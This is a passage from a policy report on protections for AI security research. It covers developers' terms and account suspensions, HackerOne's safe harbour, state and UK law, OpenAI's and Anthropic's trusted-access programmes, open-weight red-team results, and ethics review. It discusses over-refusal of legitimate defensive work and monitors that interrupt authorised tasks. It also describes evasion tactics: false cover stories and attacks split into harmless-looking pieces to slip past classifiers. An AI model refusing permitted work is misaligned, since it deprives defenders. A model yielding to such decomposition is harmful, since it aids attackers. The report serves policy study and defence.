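Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* later summarised the finding that none of them offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some promised not to take legal action over security research, but these promises generally covered research on traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, not safeguard bypasses or attempts to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

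Two companies went somewhat further. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its service but made no explicit legal promise, according to a post by several of the researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the study, but it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered.

Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending researchers' accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney suspended accounts most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly locked out an artist who showed that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Lost subscriptions can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address. The team could find an appeals process at only three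 of the seven developers.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened but not how common they were. It comes mainly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who withheld most details to protect people's identities. The researchers acknowledged that their sample left out anyone the terms had deterred from doing the research at all. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Many researchers avoided the risk of losing an account by running Meta's Llama 2 on their own computers, although Meta's licence still allowed it to withdraw their right to use the model.

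The study proposed an exchange of duties between developers and researchers. Developers would make a legal promise not to sue over good-faith research, to treat it as authorised under computer-crime law, and to waive any terms that prohibited it. They would also make a technical promise to avoid penalising researchers' accounts, offer independent review of applications for access, and restore any accounts they had wrongly suspended. Both promises would cover every kind of undesirable output that the terms prohibited, so research on bias would no longer be left unprotected.

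In return, researchers would test only systems within scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting services or looking at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the legal promise would cover only people who had kept to the rules, which a court could check afterwards. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the activity is still going on. The study therefore suggests that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them.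 If developers chose only a few such bodies, however, many researchers would still have nobody to apply to. The alternative is an independent appeals process, which would leave researchers without access while they waited.

The legal promise would protect researchers from the developer's own lawsuits, but no developer can protect them from criminal prosecution, and generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. For these cases, the study recommended that governments protect researchers, through legislation if necessary.

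In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so (FAS, 2024).

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations. In January 2026 it turned much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal into a standard text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, as Help Net Security reported in *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. An organisation that adopts the statement accepts good-faith AI research as authorised activity and makes several promises to the researchers.

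The opening clause limits these promises to AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, and to research reported while its programme is active. A researcher who tests a system, finds nothing and files no report may therefore have no protection. According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, adopting the statement also does not widen the scope of an existing programme. If an organisation has listed its website but not its chatbot, the chatbot stays out of scope.

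The organisation then promises to waive, "on a limited basis", any of its terms that would interfere with good-faith research. It also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass the technical measures that protect a system within scope. This addresses the threat of a lawsuit from that organisation under Section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It does not bind prosecutors, who may learn of the research in some other way.

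If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the organisation will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the organisation has the relevant information. This could help in court, but the organisation does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

The definition of good-faith AI research is wider than the Justice Department's. It includes testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and it leaves out the department's requirement that testing be the researcher's sole purpose. A chatbot's bias could count as an unintended outcome. But researchers must still use their findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it. In the recruitment example, the user may be the employer, while the people harmed are the applicants, so a strict reading could exclude the study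 of bias.

The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition. They are:

- withholding findings until someone pays for them;
- damaging systems unnecessarily or taking sensitive data;
- copying an AI system to build a competing product.

Under the remaining clauses, the organisation cannot authorise research on anyone else's AI systems, and its promises do not bind other companies. If the insurer in the earlier example adopted the statement, researchers could rely on it when testing the insurer's chatbot, but not when attacking the developer's service. Under another clause, researchers who are unsure whether something is allowed should ask before they do it.

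HackerOne tells customers that they should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that they may not withdraw protection retroactively. This improves on the "sole discretion" that Meta and Anthropic claimed in 2024. However, HackerOne names no arbitrator for disagreements. The two sides are supposed to consult best practices and standards, which are less settled for AI than for ordinary software.

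The framework does not include the technical half of the 2024 proposal. Exempting researchers from the terms removes the usual reason for suspending their accounts, but an automated system may suspend them anyway, and the statement contains no procedure for restoring them. Organisations also have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas new programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for security research by default. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control through their own research programmes. Anthropic's policy defined good-faith research more narrowly than HackerOne does, as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability that qualifies for a report.

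### State AI laws

US states have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, and some of these laws mention cyberattacks. In August 2026, Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states and found that measures in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had become law (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026). None of the ten bills makes researchers liable or creates a new offence for them, but none gives them a safe harbour.

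The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks. Disclose.io worries that developers will respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, even when the system's owner has given a researcher permission. A Michigan bill covers cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not distinguish between a criminal and a penetration tester with a signed scope. California's law and several similar measures cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That limit excludes most human-directed research, but perhaps not an AI agent that carries out an authorised test on its own.

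These definitions apply only to very large harms. The California group of laws and bills sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test causes anything close to that. Disclose.io accepts this, but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory cause such harm. It presents this as an inference. Developers were already refusing requests for help with attacks before anyone drafted the bills, so it would be hard to tell how much the laws contributed to any later increase in refusals.

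Connecticut's law comes closest to recognising permission. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, and that damages data or systems or makes them unavailable. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, and developers need not plan for it as one. They can still refuse to help with it, because the law does not prohibit them from treating authorised research as misuse.

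### The United Kingdom

Britain's main hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Researchers have long campaigned for a legal defence. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, said police came to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to the WannaCry attack of 2017. He said reform would let him concentrate on his work without worrying about breaking the law.

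The CyberUp Campaign has proposed a statutory defence, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). To use it, a researcher would have to show, among other things, that the benefits of the work outweighed its potential harms and that they had taken all reasonable steps to limit the risks. The campaign lists eight places that already protect such work. Including the United States is generous, because the American policy gives researchers no enforceable rights.

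Portugal's protection is much stronger. A law passed in 2025 allows some security research without the owner's explicit permission. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful actions such as installing malware. Once the owner fixes the problem, they have ten days to delete any data they obtained. In these cases the law gives permission, so the first layer is unnecessary.

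Lord Holmes and other members of the House of Lords tried to add a defence for researchers to the Crime and Policing Bill, as Holmes explained in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue*, but the bill became law without it on 29 April 2026. In the King's Speech the following month, the government announced that a new National Security Bill would include changes to the Computer Misuse Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Until Parliament passes a defence, researchers in Britain still need the owner's consent.

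Even that is not enough for testing whether an AI model will produce sexual images of children. Making or possessing such images is a crime in Britain, including when AI generates them, so a developer that tested its own model could break the law if the safeguards failed. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) reported that developers could not carry out this testing at all.

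In November 2025, the government introduced a "technology testing defence" for tests involving child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. It would allow technology companies and child protection charities to become authorised testers (Lord Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The government told the House of Lords that ministers can change the list of offences the defence covers (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department asked for the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

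According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the new Act lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess image generators designed for child abuse material, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. The Act does not authorise any tester directly. The Secretary of State must give this permission through regulations, and a UK government memorandum on the amendments specifies that Parliament must approve a draft of them first.

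The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as "prospective". The law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. The older offences of making and possessing the images apply in the meantime.

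The new offence has its own defences for the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who acts to prevent or investigate crime. A researcher might be able to rely on the last of these, but only by proving it after being charged. With authorisation under the testing defence, they would know their legal position before they began. A charity or developer can get that authorisation only if regulations are in force that cover both the organisation and the planned test.

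## How do AI companies check that a user's purpose is defensive?

An AI company usually cannot see who owns the system a user wants to test, or what the user will do with the results. The same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might plan to fix them, or to exploit them in someone else's copy of the software.

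Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because they can easily lie. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives "I am a penetration tester" as an example of a cover story. The paper comes from Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients. Its graders score what the user asked for, regardless of any cover story. Some attackers also have the resources to make a story convincing. In November 2025, according to the paper, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations.

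AI companies have therefore started to collect evidence from outside the conversation. They do this mainly through trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. The company checks who the user is, binds them by contract, and monitors what they do with the model.

### Joining OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more permissive models. In April the company announced that it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explained that the company wanted to use objective criteria, such as the "know your customer" checks that banks use, rather than decide arbitrarily who gets access.

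The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. In both tiers, some models refuse fewer security requests than they do for the public.

According to OpenAI's help page of November 2026, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They turn on extra account security, which disables passwords, and register a physical security key. Then they verify their identity, and OpenAI reviews the request, which it may still refuse.

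The checks establish that the applicant is a real person and make the account hard to steal, so the person OpenAI vetted is probably the one using it. They are much weaker evidence of purpose, because a criminal can also have a passport and a security key.

Organisations fill in a longer form about the company, its main contact and its planned work. The person who submits the form must pass an identity check, and OpenAI checks basic information about the business. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which comes closer to checking who will benefit from the work.

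After an organisation is approved, its staff get access only once an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. Staff doing ordinary work keep the standard safeguards.

### What a business customer promises

Organisations also accept an addendum to their contract with OpenAI. In the version that OpenAI was using in August 2026, the customer promises that:

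- the information on its application form is true, and it will report any material changes;
- only its own staff with a valid need will have access, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes";
- it will not share or sell that access without OpenAI's written consent;
- it will immediately report any use it suspects is unauthorised or outside the approved purposes, even by its own staff;
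- it will cover what OpenAI owes to third parties because someone used the customer's credentials in breach of the addendum.

Giving false or misleading information on the form is a material breach of both the addendum and the main contract, which generally means the other side can end the agreement. Failing to report a change is also a material breach, but the wording is inconsistent about which changes count. The customer promises to report *material* changes, while the breach clause covers any changed information. Read literally, the breach clause could apply to a firm that forgot to report a new contact person.

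The addendum prohibits "Cyber Abuse", which it defines to include unauthorised access, credential theft, malware and social engineering (deceiving people to gain access or information). It exempts defence, education, research and authorised testing, as long as the activity doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or "provide actionable assistance for abuse".

These clauses come unusually close to combining all three conditions: the purpose must be defensive, live targets require authorisation, and the work must not give an abuser actionable assistance. The addendum has no separate rule about what a customer may publish. Publishing a working exploit might count as actionable assistance, and a customer who wanted to be sure would have to ask.

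The November help page defines abuse differently, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The definition includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Using an otherwise acceptable technique outside the agreed scope is therefore abuse, as it would be under a penetration tester's rules of engagement.

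The contract increases the financial risk of lying. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply to the addendum, so a company that broke it could face unlimited claims. Government bodies that cannot legally accept unlimited liability are exempt from this term. The threat should deter an established company with money and a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who applies through a shell company and abandons it when caught. It may also discourage small, honest firms from applying if they cannot afford the risk.

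Researchers with OpenAI's approval still need the consent of whoever owns the system they are testing. The approval also does not cover attacks on OpenAI's own models, which are a matter for safe harbours.

### Monitoring and loss of access

Approved users are still monitored. OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, to look for signs of misuse. The model may refuse a request that seems dangerous, or OpenAI may block it, slow it or pass it to a different model. Monitoring can provide evidence of a user's purpose that an application form cannot, because it shows what the user does after approval.

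A single request often doesn't reveal enough to judge a user's purpose. Oathout and colleagues explain that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, so Scale grades whole conversations. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI now looks for patterns across conversations.

An individual who has not misused the model can still lose access by turning off the extra account security or no longer having a suitable key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Even after restoring the settings, the person has to verify their identity and apply again to regain access. Support staff cannot override a verification decision or describe the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so even defenders there cannot use it.

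The addendum lets OpenAI suspend or end a business customer's access without a refund, "in its sole discretion". OpenAI says it prefers objective criteria, and it may use them to decide whom to admit, but this clause gives it broad power to remove customers afterwards. OpenAI would need to act quickly if it saw an attack in progress, but the same power would also cover a mistaken suspension.

### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Astra

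OpenAI released the programme's first specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers in April 2026. It was trained to refuse legitimate security work less often and to analyse compiled software without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May and differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in which tasks it would perform. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) stated that the first preview was not intended to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, and recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most teams.

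GPT-6 Astra raised a harder problem because OpenAI considered the general-purpose model itself dangerous. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the model widely but restricted advanced security work to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, among them the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose them well.

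For everyone else, Astra refuses more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also trained Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The company warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work and even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It promised to extend advanced access through Daybreak Blue later, but had not done so by late November. Blue users still had the standard safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and only Red organisations could have them reduced.

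Within Daybreak Red, GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, requires its own approval. Organisations that use it through OpenAI's programming interface must send requests from network addresses they have listed in advance. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses the risk that the model may act outside the agreed scope even when the customer is honest.

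### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic was more restrictive at first. When it introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. OpenAI, meanwhile, was opening its programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that AI companies should not be the "sole determinants" of who gets access (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*).

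The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers, the lowest of which is open to individuals. The table compares the requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis | Identity or business checks, account security |
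| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis | Identity or business checks, description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of the team's work and security |
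| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

For its higher tiers, Anthropic requires a company's own red team to show proof of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team also gives its name, leader and approximate size, and supports this with professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

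These records are the kind of context that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* recommends, because they are hard to fabricate. They show that a team has done legitimate work before, so its next request is more likely to be legitimate. The team also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this is a general promise about future tests, and Anthropic does not ask for a signed scope before each one.

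Anthropic also considers whom the work is for. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it might refuse an organisation if its main business was not defensive or if someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass capabilities on or put them to another use, but it does admit government red teams. OpenAI addresses a similar risk through its extra contract terms for government users, which prohibit offensive operations.

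Both companies restrict work for outside clients. A security firm with access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, needs a second approval before using it on a customer's systems. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the customer never sees the raw output. Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to people nobody had vetted.

Anthropic's programme loosens only cybersecurity safeguards. Restrictions on biology stay in place in every tier, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access gets no more help with dangerous biology than any other user.

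### Defenders who fail the checks

When most applicants are honest, even a fairly accurate check refuses more defenders than attackers. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. One check refuses 90% of the attackers and 5% of the defenders. A stricter one refuses 99% of the attackers but also 20% of the defenders. (The numbers are invented.)

| Check | Attackers refused | Attackers admitted | Defenders refused |
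|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Stricter | 99 | 1 | 1,980 |

With the looser check, about 85% of the people refused are defenders. The stricter check stops nine more attackers but also refuses 1,485 more defenders. The stricter check could still be the right choice if each attacker would do enormous damage, as OpenAI fears with Astra, but not if the attackers could do the same damage with another model.

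Verification can also go wrong for technical reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that an error in its verification process had led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the error was in approving these people or in removing them.

On OpenAI's forum, one user wrote in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that they lost access after being approved for more than a month, and that the new check found them ineligible. Support reportedly told them it could not change the result. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, described losing access after one day. Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts, and they do not show how many defenders were affected.

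Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This gives people a way to correct a mistake, but Anthropic also decides the second application. Longpre and colleagues proposed an independent appeals process in 2024.

The speed of a check matters as well as its accuracy. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in late 2026 because of high demand. A two-day wait is short for planned work but long for a company that is already under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

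### Researchers without an employer

Anthropic and OpenAI both trust organisations more than individuals to have a good purpose. Individuals can apply only for each company's lowest tier of access, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes its Mythos models with reduced safeguards, while OpenAI's, Daybreak Blue, leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place.

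Neither tier covers the full range of offensive research, and some independent researchers do that work. A one-person consultancy could qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it had a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws or a suitable accreditation. Otherwise it would need at least two certified testers, so it could not qualify. An employee of a large company might qualify easily with less experience than the consultant.

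AI companies have practical reasons to prefer organisations to individuals. Organisations can control devices, check employees' backgrounds and pay damages, and an employee's colleagues may notice misuse. But a rule based on affiliation excludes honest people who don't belong to an institution, and it can still admit a dishonest employee of a respected organisation.

AI safety researchers face a further difficulty because the programmes are for cybersecurity. The team in the invented fraud study isn't looking for a flaw in software, so it may get little from either programme even if it belongs to a university.

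### Privacy

Applicants must share information about themselves to get access. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs an official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Once approved, most users must let the company keep records of their work so that it can look for misuse, and a person may review what the automated systems flag.

These records can be sensitive, because a security team's requests may describe flaws that its employer has not fixed or contain a client's code. Many businesses therefore use zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their requests or the replies. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with this arrangement from the programme. Anthropic now accepts those that have an exemption for its most capable models, and plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

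OpenAI does not offer zero data retention with Daybreak by default, and has warned that it may restrict permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. The conflict between zero data retention and monitoring is difficult to avoid, because a company that relies on monitoring to catch people who lied on their application needs data on how they use the model.

### Open-weight models

Access controls work only for models that a company runs itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, a contract or monitoring. Scale AI's test, published in November 2026, gives some idea of how much such models will help.

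In September, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks, each a single message. The requests covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and used 20 tactics to get the models to cooperate. A language model then judged the answers and counted an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

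An open-weight model had the most violations, at 44% of requests (roughly 810). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1% (fewer than 19 violations each). The gap suggests that an attacker refused by a closed model could turn to an open-weight one instead.

The test measured models' willingness to help more directly than the danger of their answers, because an answer can be specific enough to act on and still contain code that fails. It also used single messages, which is not how many attackers work. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, with human experts judging the results. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it gains commercially if readers conclude that models need more of it. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but they would be more convincing if an independent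 group repeated the test.

Oathout and colleagues argue that a closed model that will not explain a basic security tool to a developer protects nobody, because the attacker will use a more permissive model instead. Some researchers similarly believe that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

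This argument is strongest for help that open-weight models already give competently. It is weaker for the most advanced work, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, if only a few closed models can do it, because an attacker who has to use a less capable model may fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available.

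The value of that time depends on who can use it. Large organisations with approved red teams can search their systems with the strongest models now. Independent researchers and small firms often look after software that many others rely on, but if they cannot pass the checks, they may have to search for its flaws with the same open-weight models as the attackers. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to admit more of these researchers and firms but could also lead it to admit customers too readily.

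## How do ethics boards and conferences review research on attacks?

When an AI company approves a user, it checks who they are and roughly what they do, but not the design of their study or what they plan to publish. For academic research, ethics boards and conferences review those. A university's ethics board can review a study before it starts, but usually only if people take part in it. A conference can consider harm to anyone, but it sees the paper after the experiment is over.

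### What an ethics board examines

In the United States, government-funded research on people needs approval from an institutional review board, and universities generally require the same for other research on people. The board checks that participants will give informed consent, that researchers will protect participants' data, and that the risks are reasonable. Under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule, research on people broadly means obtaining information about living individuals by interacting with them, or using private information that identifies them. A study that does neither generally needs no review, whatever it produces.

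The Common Rule also directs boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings when weighing its harms. A board reviewing the invented study of chatbots and fraudulent messages would therefore consider whether the volunteers understood what they had agreed to, but not how a fraudster could use the published paper.

If the team replaced its volunteers with a language model that scored each message for credibility, the study would no longer have human participants. The board might then never see it, even though the messages could be just as convincing to a victim.

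Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that ethics boards work across many disciplines, often lack expertise in computer security, and may decline to review the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Some countries have no equivalent boards. In nine of the papers the team examined, the researchers said they had wanted a review but had no board to ask.

### The Linux kernel study

The best-known failure of ethics review in computer security began in August 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty code changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could slip flaws into open-source software. They used false identities, according to a report quoted by Machek in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). The developers who checked the changes had not agreed to take part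 in an experiment.

The researchers had no approval from their ethics board. During peer review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the field's main conferences, reviewers advised them to contact the board. The board decided that the project was not research on human subjects. The experiment deceived the people who carried out a procedure for accepting code, although its apparent subject was the procedure.

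Four researchers complained to the conference chairs that November. One of them later explained the objection in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, a comment posted on the Linux news site LWN.net under the name rmayr (2021). The commenter argued that an experiment without consent is unethical if it has any harmful effect, including wasting people's time.

IEEE S&P accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it in 2021 during a public dispute. By then, kernel developers had begun an emergency review of code that university members had contributed. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed".

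A better decision by the board would have solved only part of the problem. If the board had counted the developers as participants, it could have required consent or a less deceptive design. But the paper also explained how to get flaws into software that much of the world relies on, and the board's remit still wouldn't have covered how attackers might use that knowledge.

### How conferences became ethics reviewers

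Conferences had begun paying attention to ethics before the Minnesota case. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced the history of ethics rules at the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS and ACM CCS. They analysed 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms, and searched papers published from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related terms. They also interviewed ten senior members of the field, mostly current or former chairs, and ten junior researchers.

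USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence of its call for papers. NDSS followed in 2015 and the other two in 2017. In 2022, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up research ethics committees. Nine of the 20 interviewees linked the growing attention to ethics to the Minnesota study, though one senior researcher thought the study had only sped up a change that was already happening.

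At a conference with an ethics committee, reviewers flag papers that worry them. One or two committee members then read each flagged paper and question its authors through the submission system. The committee can only make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide. The chairs sometimes publish a controversial paper with a public statement about its ethics on the first page. One such paper was Encore, a study of internet censorship that raised concerns about risks to users in countries with repressive governments.

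Some interviewees saw these statements as a warning to other researchers, while others thought they set a bad precedent. Readers may also miss a statement, because researchers often post their own copy of a paper online without it.

The committees cannot prevent harm from an experiment that has already taken place. They also depend on reviewers to flag problems, and a reviewer who concentrates on the technical work may miss them. One interviewee suggested that committees should also check a random sample of unflagged papers. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee before starting a study, but at least four senior ones thought there were too few people to provide this. Two senior interviewees recalled that such a service had closed because few researchers used it.

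### A paper at USENIX Security 2026

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules of the four. Suppose that a team has found a safeguard bypass that works on several companies' chatbots, and submits a paper about it by the conference's February 2026 deadline. (The study is invented, but the rules are real.)

The paper must include an "Ethical Considerations" appendix of up to one page. The team also confirms on the submission site that it considered the ethics of the research, believes it acted ethically, and has ethical plans for after publication.

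By default, the appendix presents a stakeholder analysis. The team identifies everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves. For each of them, USENIX asks how the research procedures may have affected them and how publication might, now and in future. The analysis for the chatbot study might begin like this:

| Stakeholder | Harm from the tests | Harm from publication | Mitigation |
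|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot developers | Computing costs, staff time | More attacks on their products | Fewer tests, early private report |
| Other customers | Disrupted service | Loss of features that developers switch off | Tests spread over quiet periods |
| Possible fraud victims | None | Fraudsters learn the bypass | Exact requests withheld |
| The research team | Disturbing output, account bans | Legal threats | Legal advice, freedom to opt out |

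The rules distinguish tangible harms, such as losing money, from violations of people's rights. Reading another customer's conversations during a test would violate that person's privacy even if they lost nothing and never found out. The team must also describe the harms that its mitigations do not remove. Withholding the exact requests, for example, would not stop a skilled reader from working out similar ones.

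Next, the team explains why it decided to do the research and, separately, why it decided to publish. It can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the work violates anyone's rights, or do both. If the two approaches lead to different conclusions, the team has to explain which it followed and why. They plausibly would have in the Minnesota case, because a warning about a weakness in the Linux kernel might be worth some hours of the developers' time, but the researchers took that time by deception.

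USENIX tells authors to ask how someone outside the project would judge the work, and not to pick the decision they want and then find an argument for it. They cannot justify a procedure by pointing to an earlier paper that used it, and approval from an ethics board does not replace their own ethical analysis. According to the guidelines, the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is finished.

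*The Menlo Report* had already asked researchers to consider everyone a study might affect. The ethics appendix shows reviewers the researchers' reasoning, but it doesn't make the researchers impartial, because a team that has spent a year on a project has an interest in reaching a conclusion that favours it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written partly with the new appendix requirement in mind, suggests more charitably that ethics sections may be poor because researchers are unaware of the ethical implications of their work.

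USENIX tightened its rules in 2026. Authors must complete the stakeholder analysis or justify a different method, whereas in 2025 they did not have to follow the guidelines precisely.

The conference still does not require researchers to get the owner's permission before testing a live service, as a penetration tester would. They may test without it if they have analysed the possible harm to the provider and its users and looked for ways to reduce even small risks. If they broke the terms of service, they should at least have weighed the risks of doing so and concluded that it was appropriate. The 2026 guidelines accept that researchers may want to leave some or all of this justification out of the paper, since a written admission could help a company sue them.

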